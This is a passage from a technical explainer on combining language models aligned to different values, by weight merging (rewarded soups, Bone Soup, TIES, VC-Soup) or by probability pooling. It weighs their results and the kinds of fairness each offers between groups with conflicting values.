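Going beyond the trained models is riskier than staying between them. If a user in the two-weight example cares only about r₁, the coefficients are 3 and −2, and the merged model is at about (1, 0.06). It scores −0.87 on r₁, while the model trained on r₁ alone scores 0. A larger b reduces this problem but also brings the method closer to an ordinary rewarded soup.

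Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, prove when Bone Soup beats a rewarded soup that uses λ = μ, for two rewards that each fall equally steeply in every direction but differ in steepness. With b = 0.6, it does so whenever the priority on the first reward is between about 0.14 and 0.86. The theorem gives no guarantee outside that range. The comparison favors Bone Soup, because Rame and colleagues had shown that a rewarded soup with the right coefficients is already optimal in this setting. The theorem therefore shows that Bone Soup can make up for badly chosen coefficients. The two-weight example is stronger evidence for the method, because there it beats even the best point on the original line.

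### How well Bone Soup worked

Xie and colleagues tested the method on acting as an assistant, summarizing Reddit posts and answering questions that need long answers. They used LLaMA-2 with 7 billion weights for the first two tasks and a smaller model, T5-large, for the third. They measured hypervolume from a poor reference point, so larger values are better, unlike in Rame and colleagues' experiments. They also averaged the scores, weighted by each user's priorities.

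| Trade-off | Hypervolume, rewarded soup | Hypervolume, Bone Soup | Weighted score, rewarded soup | Weighted score, Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful vs harmless | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.70 | 2.11 |
| Helpful vs humorous | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.89 | 2.06 |
| Faithful vs preferred summaries | 0.61 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.89 |
| Factual vs relevant | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Complete vs relevant | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
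| Factual vs complete | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Bone Soup did better on both measures in all six trade-offs. Hypervolume does not depend on which user receives which merge. Better matching of coefficients to priorities therefore could not by itself have raised it, so the available merges must have improved.

Blending seems to matter more than the exact choice of matrix. On the long-answer task, the team compared three circulant matrices with eight randomly constructed ones. The rewarded soup ranked last of the twelve methods in every trade-off, and one of the random matrices had the same average rank as the circulant matrix with b = 0.7.

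The coefficients matter too. Merging the blended models with λ = μ gave worse results than a rewarded soup in one long-answer trade-off and only slightly better results in the other two. This is expected, because setting λ = μ ignores the blending. With b = 0.6, a user who cares only about factual accuracy would get a model trained 40% on something else.

On Reddit summaries, Bone Soup achieved a lower hypervolume (1.12) than Rewards-in-Context (1.23), which trains one model to follow target scores written into the prompt. But Rewards-in-Context was less reliable at following changes in priorities. Xie and colleagues compared pairs of users and checked whether the user with the higher priority on each objective also got the higher score on it. This held for 82% of pairs with Rewards-in-Context and all pairs with Bone Soup. By the same measure, Bone Soup was slightly worse than a rewarded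 soup in two of the long-answer trade-offs (98% against 100%, and 93% against 98%).

Better geometry may not explain all of Bone Soup's improvement. Training on a single reward was less stable, and some runs had to stop early because the model had moved too far from the reference model. A model trained mainly on factual accuracy, with some of the other rewards mixed in, scored higher on factual accuracy than one trained on factual accuracy alone. So the rewarded soup's parent models had not reached their peaks, although the quadratic analysis assumes they had, and part of Bone Soup's advantage may come from better training. Bone Soup also moves the merged model further from the reference model as a final step, which improved the results in the one trade-off where the team tested it. The team evaluated the results with reward models and GPT-4, not human judges.

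Blending also prevents groups with different values from training their models independently, because every training run needs every group's reward model and adding a group changes all the blends.

### Equal coefficients, unequal losses

Suppose that r₁ and r₂ belong to two groups rather than to two objectives of one user. An equal merge seems fair because both groups have the same coefficient. But it costs the first group 2 points and the second group 5, because the second group's reward falls more steeply as the model moves away from its optimum. Other points on the same line divide the losses differently:

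| Coefficients (group 1, group 2) | Group 1 loses | Group 2 loses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| 0.39, 0.61 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.29, 0.71 | 4.08 | 1.63 | 2.86 |

The coefficients that minimize the average loss reverse the inequality, so the group with the flatter reward loses more. An intermediate merge gives both groups the same loss. A developer who sets equal coefficients to stay neutral is still choosing how to divide the loss between them, probably without knowing what that division is.

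Whether the equal merge is unfair depends on how we compare the groups' scores. If each group had to use the other's model, the first would lose 8 points and the second 20. With the equal merge, each group loses a quarter of that, as always happens when rewards are quadratic and each model maximizes its own group's reward. By this relative standard, the merge treats the groups identically. To say that the second group loses more, we have to assume that a point means the same to both groups.

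Reward models give little reason to assume this, because the gap between two scores reflects how consistently annotators preferred one answer, not how much they cared. A group whose members often disagree will tend to get smaller score gaps than a nearly unanimous group. Coefficients chosen to minimize the average loss would then give the divided group less influence over the merged model, even if its members care just as much about the outcome.

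## What would a compromise between the models' answers look like?

A developer with several value-specific models can keep them separate and combine the probabilities they assign to each answer, rather than combining their weights. This makes the kind of compromise clear, so it also provides a standard for judging merges.

There are two common ways to combine the models' probabilities. A mixture takes their weighted arithmetic average, as if someone drew one model at random for each answer. Geometric pooling raises each model's probabilities to the power of that model's coefficient, multiplies them across models, and rescales the results to sum to 1. According to *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026), the mixture is also known as linear pooling, and geometric pooling as logarithmic pooling or a product of experts.

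Suppose the grieving user from earlier could get one of three replies. One affirms the user's faith, one says that healing takes time without mentioning religion, and one offers sympathy and asks what has helped so far. Both groups find the third reply acceptable, though neither likes it best.

| Reply | Group A's model | Group B's model | Equal mixture | Equal geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
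| Religious | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.355 | 0.18 |
| Secular | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.355 | 0.18 |
| Sympathetic question | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

For the pooled column, the religious and secular replies each get √(0.70 × 0.01) ≈ 0.084, and the third reply gets √(0.29 × 0.29) = 0.29. Dividing each by their total, 0.457, gives the probabilities in the table.

The mixture picks one group's model at random and gives that model's reply. In 71% of conversations, the other model would almost never give that reply. Geometric pooling usually produces the reply that both groups accept.

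### Where geometric pooling comes from

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, showed that geometric pooling follows from the way developers usually train on preferences. Their derivation starts from the earlier formula for the best model under a KL penalty, which for reward R₁ and an answer y is

π₁(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(R₁(y)/β) / Z₁

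where π_ref is the reference model and Z₁ makes the probabilities sum to 1. As in DPO, taking logarithms recovers the reward:

R₁(y) = β × log(π₁(y) / π_ref(y)) + β × log Z₁

Now take a user with priorities μ₁ and μ₂. The best model for the weighted sum of the two rewards has the same form as before:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^((μ₁R₁(y) + μ₂R₂(y))/β)

The symbol ∝ means "equal after rescaling". Substituting the recovered rewards gives

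π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (π₁(y)/π_ref(y))^μ₁ × (π₂(y)/π_ref(y))^μ₂

The Z terms have gone because they are the same for every answer. The priorities sum to 1, so π_ref cancels too:

π*(y) ∝ π₁(y)^μ₁ × π₂(y)^μ₂

This is geometric pooling with the priorities as coefficients. It produces the target model of retraining on the weighted rewards, but requires no new training or access to the reward models. It also removes the mismatch between λ and μ that complicates merging, because the right coefficients are the priorities themselves.

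In the three-reply example, suppose the reference model gives each reply the same probability and β is 1. Group A's rewards are then about 4.25 for the religious reply, 0 for the secular one and 3.37 for the sympathetic question. Group B's are the same, but with the religious and secular replies swapped. The sympathetic question has the highest average reward, at 3.37 against 2.12 for each of the other two.

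Training the models harder makes the two rules diverge. If β falls to 0.5, each model puts most of its probability on its top answer and only 15% on the sympathetic question. The mixture therefore also gives the question 15%, while geometric pooling gives it 86%.

The derivation assumes that all the models share the same reference model and β, and that each is the best possible model for its reward. If group B's model had half the β of group A's, pooling would in effect count B's reward twice as heavily. Shi and colleagues also proved a bound on how far pooling falls short when the models are only close to the best possible. The bound depends on the largest error in any answer's log-probability, which could be large for long answers.

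The KL penalty stops the models from drifting, and finding a compromise also depends on it. Shi and colleagues imagine two groups with opposite favorites and two other answers, one worth half a point to both groups and one worth nothing to either. Without a penalty, each model would always give its group's favorite, so neither merging nor pooling the models could show which of the other two answers is the good compromise. The penalty keeps some probability on second choices, and the compromise has to come from those.

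If developers penalized the KL divergence in the opposite direction, the same reasoning would lead approximately to a harmonic mean of the probabilities, which would give the sympathetic question 88%. So geometric pooling is the right rule for a particular training goal, and people who reject that goal can reasonably prefer a different rule.

### In what sense is each rule fair?

In a mixture, each group's model writes a share of the answers equal to its coefficient. This is fair in the way a lottery is, and no view disappears, which is useful for reproducing a population's spread of opinion. But a user who asks one question gets only one answer, and in the example, 35.5% of the time it is the one the user's group likes least, compared with 18% under geometric pooling.

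Geometric pooling is fair in a utilitarian sense, because it maximizes the weighted sum of the groups' rewards minus the KL penalty. In the example, each group's expected reward is 2.91 with pooling and 2.49 with the mixture. When the groups are less symmetrical, one of them can do worse with pooling than with the mixture. Whether pooling is fair in this sense also depends on whether a point of reward means the same to both groups, which is as doubtful here as it was for merging. A developer who wanted to protect the worst-off group would have to choose the coefficients for that purpose.

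*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that each rule minimizes the average KL divergence between the combined model and the groups' models, but in opposite directions. In practice, geometric pooling avoids answers that even one group's model almost never gives, while a mixture keeps answers that even one group's model often gives. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first tendency consensus-seeking and the second coverage-seeking.

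Under both rules, a group gains nothing by splitting into identical groups that share its coefficient. The same is true of a merge, since averaging identical copies of a model produces the same model.

Under geometric pooling, though, strong objections affect the result more than strong support. If group A's model raised its probability for the religious reply from 0.70 to 0.90, that reply's score before rescaling would rise by 13%. If group B's model lowered its probability from 0.01 to 0.001, the score would fall by 68%. If either model gave the reply a probability of zero, its pooled probability would also be zero. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts this sensitivity to low probabilities as a strength when the parties are forecasters, because an expert who considers an event nearly impossible may know something that the others don't. When the parties are groups with different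 values, it protects people from answers they find abhorrent, but it also gives extreme positions more influence.

In a simple example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one party assigns two outcomes probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999, while the other assigns 0.5 to each. An equal-weight pool gives about 0.03 and 0.97, much closer to the confident party, whereas a mixture would give 0.25 and 0.75. A group that could choose its own β would therefore have a reason to choose a low one.

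Geometric pooling also can't supply a compromise that neither model would produce. Suppose each model gives its own most likely reply a probability of 0.98, and gives the other model's most likely reply and a balanced reply 0.01 each. An equal pool then gives the balanced reply about 5%. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) raises this objection for a cautious and a bold model, neither of which is likely to give the balanced response that a moderate user wants. If both groups dislike the balanced reply, pooling is right to avoid it. The objection is stronger if the reference model rarely wrote such replies, or if the user wants something that no weighted sum of the two rewards describes.

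### Does a merge behave like either of them?

Merging is identical to geometric pooling for a single token (a word or part of a word) when it averages the models' logits. Logits are the scores that a language model's final layer gives to every possible next token. The model turns them into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling, so averaging logits is the same as taking the geometric mean of the models' probabilities and rescaling the result.

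Shi and colleagues point out what happens if the value-specific models differ only in this final layer, and the layer is linear. All the models then feed it the same internal signal h, and their logits are W₁h and W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are the layer's weights. The merged model's logits are

(λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂)h = λ₁(W₁h) + λ₂(W₂h)

which is exactly the average of the parents' logits. If each of the three replies were a single token, this merge would give the sympathetic question its 63%.

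Real training usually changes many layers, which makes the match approximate at best. *Low-loss connection of weight vectors* (2020) reports an earlier finding that averaging networks' weights approximates averaging their outputs when the networks are close enough that only first-order effects matter. But a mixture and a geometric pool of models that close are also nearly the same, so the finding doesn't show which one a merge resembles when groups disagree strongly.

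The match can also fail completely, as in the earlier example of the network with two swapped units. Attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others, multiply two sets of weights, Q and K. Reversing the sign of both leaves the model's behavior unchanged, but averaging the original with the reversed copy makes both sets zero, so the merged layer can no longer give relevant tokens more weight than irrelevant ones.

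Shi and colleagues tried this with two small T5-large models, one trained for relevance and one for factual accuracy. At first, merging and pooling did about equally well. After the team reversed these signs in the last two layers of one model, merging fell noticeably behind. Pooling could not be affected, because the reversal didn't change the model's answers. Developers needn't expect this failure with ordinary fine-tuning from a shared reference model, which is very unlikely to flip the signs of whole matrices.

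### Why the best model may not be among the merges

In their second theorem, which concerns ordinary training, Shi and colleagues prove that for the KL penalty and most of its common alternatives, in some cases no merge of the value-specific models is the best model for a user's priorities. The Pareto hypothesis can therefore fail in neural networks trained with a KL penalty, as it did in the two-weight example.

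Their proof for the KL penalty uses three answers and three rewards, each giving one point for a different answer. The reference model gives all three answers equal probability, and β is 1. Each trained model uses its own hidden unit, with a weight of 1 into the unit and a weight of 1 from it to the rewarded answer. That answer gets a logit of 1 × 1 = 1 and the others get 0, which is optimal for that reward.

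Merging shrinks both weights to the merging coefficient λ, so the answer's logit shrinks to λ². A user with priorities of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 needs the second and third logits to be 1/3 and 2/3 higher than the first. This requires second and third coefficients of at least 0.58 and 0.82, but the three coefficients must sum to 1, so no merge can give this user the best model. Averaging the logits gives it exactly.

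The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common or that merging does much worse in them. In this example, the best model gives the answers probabilities of 0.23, 0.32 and 0.45, and the merge with λ = μ gives them 0.27, 0.30 and 0.42, which is fairly close.

Something similar would happen to the three replies to the grieving user in a network of this kind. If groups A and B each used their own hidden unit, the equal merge would give the religious and secular replies a probability of 0.26 each and the sympathetic question 0.48. Geometric pooling would give the same probabilities if both models had been trained with twice the β. The merge still favors the shared reply but loses some of what each group taught its model.

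### Pooling one token at a time

Applying geometric pooling to whole answers would mean comparing every possible answer, which is impossible. Shi and colleagues' multi-objective decoding applies the rule to each token instead. Each model computes probabilities for the next token from the text so far, and the method combines them and selects the token with the highest pooled score.

This shortcut can change the result considerably. Chan and colleagues showed this by giving GPT-2, an early language model, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Pooling the two sets of probabilities ought to favor people who are both physicists and authors. The team generated 200 completions and scored each one both by pooling token by token and by pooling the probabilities of the whole completion.

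Pooling whole completions favored answers like "Carl Sagan", while the token-level rule gave too much probability to answers like "a great guy". Both prompts make "a" a reasonable next word, so the token-level rule readily starts with it, even though the prompts share no good way to continue from there. Scores from pooling whole completions had a correlation of 0.958 with the model's probabilities after the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is", compared with only 0.090 for the token-level rule.

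A compromise between values could fail in the same way, by opening with bland phrases to which every group's model assigns high probability and never reaching a reply that any group wants. Merging doesn't avoid this problem, because in the one case where a merge exactly equals geometric pooling, it equals the token-level version.

Chan and colleagues develop many partial answers at once, dropping those that look poor under the pooled rule and copying the promising ones. This gets closer to pooling whole answers but takes more computation. On their text-generation tasks, which tested accuracy rather than values, rules that favor consensus, such as multiplying the models' probabilities, consistently did better than averaging them.

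### How merging compares in experiments

Shi and colleagues' best-known result comes from three copies of the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2, trained with PPO, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. For a user who cares equally about all three, pooling scored 0.44 and merging scored 0.39, which is the paper's headline improvement of 12.8%. The percentage means little because reward scores have no natural zero, but the team also published results for nine other sets of priorities.

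The table gives each method's score weighted by the user's priorities. The lottery column gives the expected score from drawing one of the three parents at random in proportion to the priorities, as a mixture does. It is calculated from the parents' published scores.

| Priorities (helpful, harmless, humorous) | Lottery | Merging | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.28 |
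| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.06 | 1.27 | 1.19 |

Pooling beat merging in seven of the ten cases. Merging won the other three, and helpfulness had a priority of at least 0.4 in all three. In two cases merging did worse than the lottery, so linear mode connectivity failed. In one of them, with equal priorities, the merge scored 0.22 on harmlessness and 0.46 on humor, while the parents' averages were 0.31 and 0.60.

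The merge also produced a different compromise from the pool. With the same coefficients, it was more helpful, less harmless and less humorous than the pool in all ten cases. Part of its deficit therefore comes from setting λ equal to μ. For the user with equal priorities, merging with coefficients of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 would have scored 0.44, the same as equal pooling. But pooling could also gain from such tuning.

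Neither method did especially well for that user. The humor model on its own averaged 0.66 across the three rewards, and the harmlessness model averaged 0.47. This is consistent with the theory, since pooling is meant to balance reward against distance from the reference model rather than maximize reward alone. Still, these scores are a reason to compare any combination with the models it combines before using it.

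Pooling came close to retraining in several tests. On Reddit summaries, it generally did better than both merging and models retrained with PPO for each set of priorities. Retraining was better at balancing harmlessness with humor, and slightly better in a test of safety and answer quality that used DPO. Pooling can beat retraining only because real training doesn't reach the optimum that the derivation assumes.

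Pooling only requires that the models divide text into the same tokens, so it also works for models that can't be merged. Shi and colleagues pooled two models with 13 billion weights each, one trained for safety and one for general answer quality, with a coding model of 7 billion. With one set of coefficients, the pooled models scored higher on coding than the coding model alone (45.1 against 41.7) and lower on toxicity (0.58 against 5).

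A second team's comparison, in *Merge and Guide*, was much less favorable to pooling. Xie and colleagues tested ordinary rewarded soups, multi-objective decoding and retraining on the same kinds of task, also with LLaMA-2. They measured hypervolume, where larger is better, on a different scale from their Bone Soup results.

| Trade-off | Merging | Pooling | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful vs humorous | 8.54 | 8.22 | 8.39 |
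| Helpful vs harmless | 6.05 | 6.22 | 5.84 |
| Faithful vs preferred summaries | 2.05 | 2.02 | 2.03 |

Merging was ahead in two of the three trade-offs, and the two methods were never more than 4% apart. Retraining's figures are probably too low, because its fronts contained at most six models, while those of the other methods contained up to eleven. The two teams used similar models and many of the same reward models, so their disagreement suggests that implementation details matter about as much as the choice between merging and pooling.

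### When a merge is close enough

The main argument for merging is that it needs less computation and memory than pooling. Pooling runs every model for every token, so serving ten groups takes about ten times the computation of a merge, and all ten models have to stay in memory. Shi and colleagues reduce the memory needed by storing the models as adapters, but each model still has to process the text.

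Merging can also replace other ways of combining outputs. Xie and colleagues trained value models, which steer a language model by scoring its possible next tokens, and compared merging them with adding up their separate scores. Merging nearly halved the running time. In five of six comparisons, merging gave a hypervolume that was at most about 3% lower, and sometimes higher. In the sixth, which balanced helpfulness with humor, it was 8% lower.

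*Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) found a similar pattern in a test that did not involve values. The paper tested four specialist versions of a small model that answers multiple-choice questions, including one trained to resist misleading instructions in the text. Averaging their weights kept 52% of the specialists' gains. Six ways of combining their predictions kept between 26% and 54%, and the only one that matched weight averaging had to run four or five models for each question. Training one model on all the data achieved 116% to 120% of the specialists' gains. For that small model, choosing joint training over combining specialists made far more difference than choosing between combining weights and combining predictions.

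Merging seems to work better when the parent models' weights changed in similar ways during fine-tuning. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) examined every pair of models from a set of 70 fine-tuned image models and found that merging helped when the two models' weight changes pointed in similar directions, and helped less as the directions diverged. All 70 models had learned the same task, so models tuned to groups with opposed values would probably have less similar weight changes.

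A merge is therefore most likely to come close to geometric pooling when a strong KL penalty has kept the parents near the reference model and their deltas don't conflict. Developers can check this by running the slower pooled system on a sample of prompts and comparing its answers with the merge's, then release the merge only if the two are close. The sample should include many of the prompts on which the groups disagree most, because almost any way of combining the models will look good on the others.

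## What happens to a merge when the values conflict?

A merge is most likely to fail on prompts where the groups disagree, because training on opposed preferences can change the same weights in incompatible ways. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality "interference". They have tried to reduce it by resolving conflicts weight by weight, by removing conflicting examples from the training data, and by training the merged model further. All three methods can raise average scores, but the first two do so partly by leaving out some of what a model would learn from its group's data.

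### Three groups and one weight

Suppose three groups each train a copy of the same reference model. One weight rises by 0.5 in group A's copy, falls by 0.3 in group B's and falls by 0.1 in group C's. Averaging the three copies equally changes the weight by (0.5 − 0.3 − 0.1) / 3, or about +0.03, which leaves it almost where it began. That might be a fair compromise, but if A's model works only when the weight is high and B's only when it is low, the merged model may work for neither group.

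*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) attributes interference to two causes. One is opposite signs, as in this example. The other is dilution, where averaging shrinks a large, important change to a weight in one model because the other models barely changed that weight. Most changes mattered little. Across eleven models, each fine-tuned for a different task, keeping only the largest 20% of the changes worked about as well as keeping all of them. Sign conflicts remained after this trimming, even between two models, and became more common as the number of merged models grew.

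Their method, TIES, has three steps:

1. Trim. In each delta, keep the largest changes (typically the top 20%) and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the positive changes and the negative changes across all the models, and choose the sign with the larger total.
3. Average. Take the mean of the changes that have the chosen sign, and ignore the others.

If trimming keeps all three changes in the example, A's positive change of 0.5 is larger than B's and C's negative changes, which total 0.4 in magnitude. The merge therefore raises the weight by the full 0.5 and discards B's and C's changes to it.

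This can work well for combining skills. With the language model T5-large, TIES scored an average of 76.9 across the tasks, compared with 73.3 for adding up the deltas and scaling the sum, and 59.6 for a plain average. Separate models for each task scored 88.8. But these tasks had correct answers, so a better merge was one that got more of them right, and choosing between conflicting signs didn't override any group's values.

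### Size as voting power

Song and Zheng consider TIES particularly valuable for models aligned to conflicting values, because it preserves "the dominant alignment signal" in each weight. In the example, though, that signal comes from one group out of three. The vote is decided by the size of the changes, which depends on the learning rate, the length of training, the strength of the KL penalty and how consistently the annotators answered. It does not measure how many people belong to a group or how much they care. The vote comes from a method for combining skills, and nobody chose it as a rule for settling disputes between groups.

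Very small differences can also change the outcome. If group C trains a little longer and its change grows from −0.1 to −0.21, the negative changes total 0.51 in magnitude and outweigh the positive side, so the merged change jumps from +0.5 to about −0.26. A plain average would have moved only from +0.03 to roughly zero.

TIES does hold a separate vote for each weight, so a group that loses on one weight can win on another. A plain average also gives larger changes more influence, but in proportion to their size. A developer could rescale the deltas to the same overall length before merging. This would stop a group from winning on most weights just by training harder, but one side would still get nothing on each contested weight.

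TIES may not be the best choice technically, either. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) compared merging methods on fine-tuned models that had not been prepared for merging and might conflict. Only simple addition of deltas reliably improved the results. TIES and similar methods mostly did not. The study also covers Model Stock, which moves the merge closer to the original model as the deltas diverge more in direction. For groups with opposed values, that amounts to falling back on the status quo, a familiar political rule but again one that nobody chose for this purpose.

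### Training only on what the values share

Xu and colleagues tried to keep the conflict out of the merged model's weights. Their method, VC-Soup, first scores the preferred and rejected answers in helpfulness and harmlessness data, using one reward model for each value. They report that the two reward models gave different answers the higher score in "a substantial fraction" of the examples, but they give no percentage.

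They then calculated a consistency score for each example. The first step is to standardize the rewards, because the reward models use different scales. The gap for each value is the preferred answer's reward minus the rejected answer's reward. With n values, the score is

consistency = (sum of the gaps) / (√n × √(sum of the squared gaps))

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and it equals 1 when the preferred answer is better by the same amount on every value. Suppose the preferred answer is better by 1.0 on helpfulness and worse by 0.5 on harmlessness. The sum of the gaps is 0.5 and the sum of their squares is 1.25, so the score is 0.5 / (√2 × √1.25), or about 0.32.

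The developer keeps only the examples above a chosen threshold. With two values, a threshold of 0.71 keeps an example only if the preferred answer scores higher on both. A threshold of 0 keeps any example whose gaps add up to more than zero, so the example above would pass. Xu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 for the filtered models in the table below. They used DPO to train one copy of the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2 on each filtered dataset, then merged the copies in the ordinary way.

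| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −0.27 | −0.52 |
| Trained on all helpfulness data | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Trained on all harmlessness data | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| Merge of those two | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Trained on filtered helpfulness data | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Trained on filtered harmlessness data | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| Merge of the filtered models (VC-Soup) | 2.20 | 0.57 |

Opposed training does not always ruin a merge. The two unfiltered models conflict, since each scores far below the reference model on the other's value, but their plain merge did much better than a lottery between them. To match the merge's average helpfulness of 1.62, a lottery would have to pick the helpfulness model 81% of the time, and its harmlessness would then average about −1.87.

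VC-Soup improved on the plain merge for both values, but most of the improvement came from the filtering. The filtered helpfulness model alone beat the plain merge on both. The filtered models' weights were also closer together, and their deltas pointed in more similar directions, which helps explain why they merged well.

The plain merge did even worse when honesty was added as a third value, scoring 1.28 on helpfulness, −1.38 on harmlessness and 0.68 on honesty. The honesty model, one of the three models merged, beat it on every value, with scores of 1.46, −0.85 and 3.80. VC-Soup scored 2.62, 0.11 and 4.44. GPT-4 also preferred VC-Soup's answers to those of every rival method on the two-value tasks. Neither the scores nor the GPT-4 comparisons involved human judges.

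### What the filter throws away

VC-Soup removes the examples that show what people want when values conflict. In the case of the grieving user, if religious users prefer the religious reply by one point and secular users prefer the secular reply by one point, the consistency score is 0, and a threshold of 0.7 removes the example. The remaining comparisons are ones on which both groups agree, such as a kind reply against a curt one. Two models trained on those examples will merge easily because they have learned nearly the same thing, but neither will have learned whether its group prefers a religious or a secular reply.

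Xu and colleagues come closest to answering this objection with an experiment that varies the threshold. As the threshold rose, the merges offered better trade-offs but covered a narrower range of them, and the team accepts that strict filtering may reduce diversity. The table shows that filtering helps people with moderate priorities but hurts those with the most one-sided priorities. For a user who cares only about harmlessness, a model scoring 1.12 was available before filtering, but the best model left afterward scores 0.71.

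This filter works well for values that a single user usually wants together, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because nobody loses a legitimate view if the model learns mainly from answers that are both. But when each reward model represents a different group, the filter removes the groups' disagreements before the merge begins, so a high score on the remaining data is not evidence that the merge has reconciled them.

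The score also identifies conflict only roughly, because it ignores the size of the gaps. An answer that is better by 2.0 on helpfulness and worse by only 0.1 on harmlessness scores 0.67 and fails the 0.7 threshold, while an answer that is better by 0.1 on both gets a perfect score of 1. A lower threshold would keep more useful trade-offs but also more conflict.

Filtering only one side's data can be enough. When the team merged a model trained on all the helpfulness data with others trained on filtered data, the trade-offs still improved as the filter became stricter. With two groups, however, this would mean asking only one to give up its disagreements.

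### Four values that mostly agree

Conflict between individual weights doesn't always mean conflict between values. In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) calculated separate improvement directions for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness in Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. An improvement direction is the set of small weight changes that would most increase the model's preference for the better answers.

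The directions had an average cosine similarity of +0.51, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. On about 71% of the weights examined, at least one of the four directions had a different sign from the others. Directions can be similar overall and still differ in sign on individual weights. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8 but disagree on the second weight. The 71% is also less disagreement than chance would produce, since four sets of random signs would disagree on 87.5% of weights.

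Kim and Lee point out that some small change to the weights would improve all four values together, because all the cosines are positive. The sign conflicts therefore don't show that one value has to get worse for the others to improve. They do suggest that a single coefficient for each model is a poor fit for most weights, which is also why the best merge in the two-weight example fell short.

The team sorted its preference data by the value that best explained each choice, trained an adapter for each of four values, and merged the adapters in equal proportions. They compared this plain merge with ordinary DPO on four starting models. In the table below, the average covers five benchmarks. The last three columns come from one of them, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly.

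| Starting model | Average, DPO | Average, merge | IFEval, before training | IFEval, DPO | IFEval, merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.10 | 39.20 | 35.92 | 35.30 | 34.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.28 | 46.36 | 39.74 | 39.25 | 34.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.26 | 40.17 | 36.60 | 36.04 | 33.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.86 | 44.48 | 28.53 | 33.64 | 35.67 |

The merge had a higher average than DPO on all four models, with three-quarters as much training. Part of this advantage comes from the value-specific models' training data, which Kim and Lee had sorted and weighted by how clearly it expressed each value. On three of the four models, the merge followed instructions less exactly than the original model, even though one of the merge's four components specialized in following instructions. This may be partly because the improvement direction for instruction following was the least similar to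 the others.

### Repairing a merge with more training

Kim and Lee's own merging rule refines TIES. It trims the deltas and elects a sign for each weight, then gives more influence to changes that agree with their value's improvement direction. Immediately after this merge, the KL divergence between the merged model and each of its four parents rose sharply. The merged model's answers had become unlike those of any parent, whereas a compromise should resemble each parent to some extent.

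On Qwen2.5-7B, the average score fell to 35.70, below both the plain merge's 46.36 and the 41.18 of the model before training. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers to difficult requests, the win rate fell from 29.80% to 0.30%.

Further training repaired most of the damage. One more round of DPO raised the average score to 46.39, almost exactly what the plain merge had scored without any repair. Kim and Lee's full method also penalizes the merged model for moving away from the average of its parents' logits, which amounts to training it toward an equal-weight geometric pool of the parents at each token. With this penalty, the average score reached 49.02, and the KL divergence from the parents fell within a few hundred training steps.

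The elaborate merge helped only as a starting point for more training. With the full repair, it outperformed both TIES (47.29) and simple addition of the deltas (46.36). The whole process takes only 15% to 19% more computing time than ordinary DPO, but people can no longer adjust the proportions freely when every change in the coefficients requires more training.

### Telling a compromise from a muddle

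Average scores can't show whether a merge is a compromise between conflicting values. Suppose two models are tested on dilemmas about whether to break a promise to help more people, and both break it half the time. One breaks it whenever doing so helps at least three more people, which is a consistent trade-off between the two values. The other picks whichever option comes first in the question, so its choices don't depend on either value.

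Rewording the questions tests whether a merged model has a coherent position, which should stay the same when the wording or the order of the options changes. If the merge is meant to choose among positions at random, single answers will vary anyway, so the test should compare how often each position comes up under each wording.

*Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026) uses this kind of check in an experiment on merging. In one of its dilemmas, a model has promised to run a workshop for two people but could run a different one for five. The researchers trained an alternative version to favor larger groups, then moved the original model's weights towards it in steps, with an equal merge at the halfway point. They repeated this with 12 random seeds and checked whether the choice stayed the same when they reordered the options. They also tested cases in which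 the two priorities agree, and compared the results with random changes of the same size. At every step, the models still identified which option kept the promise 100% of the time, so changing the priority did not damage that knowledge. However, the inputs had a fixed structure, which makes consistency much easier to maintain than in open conversation.

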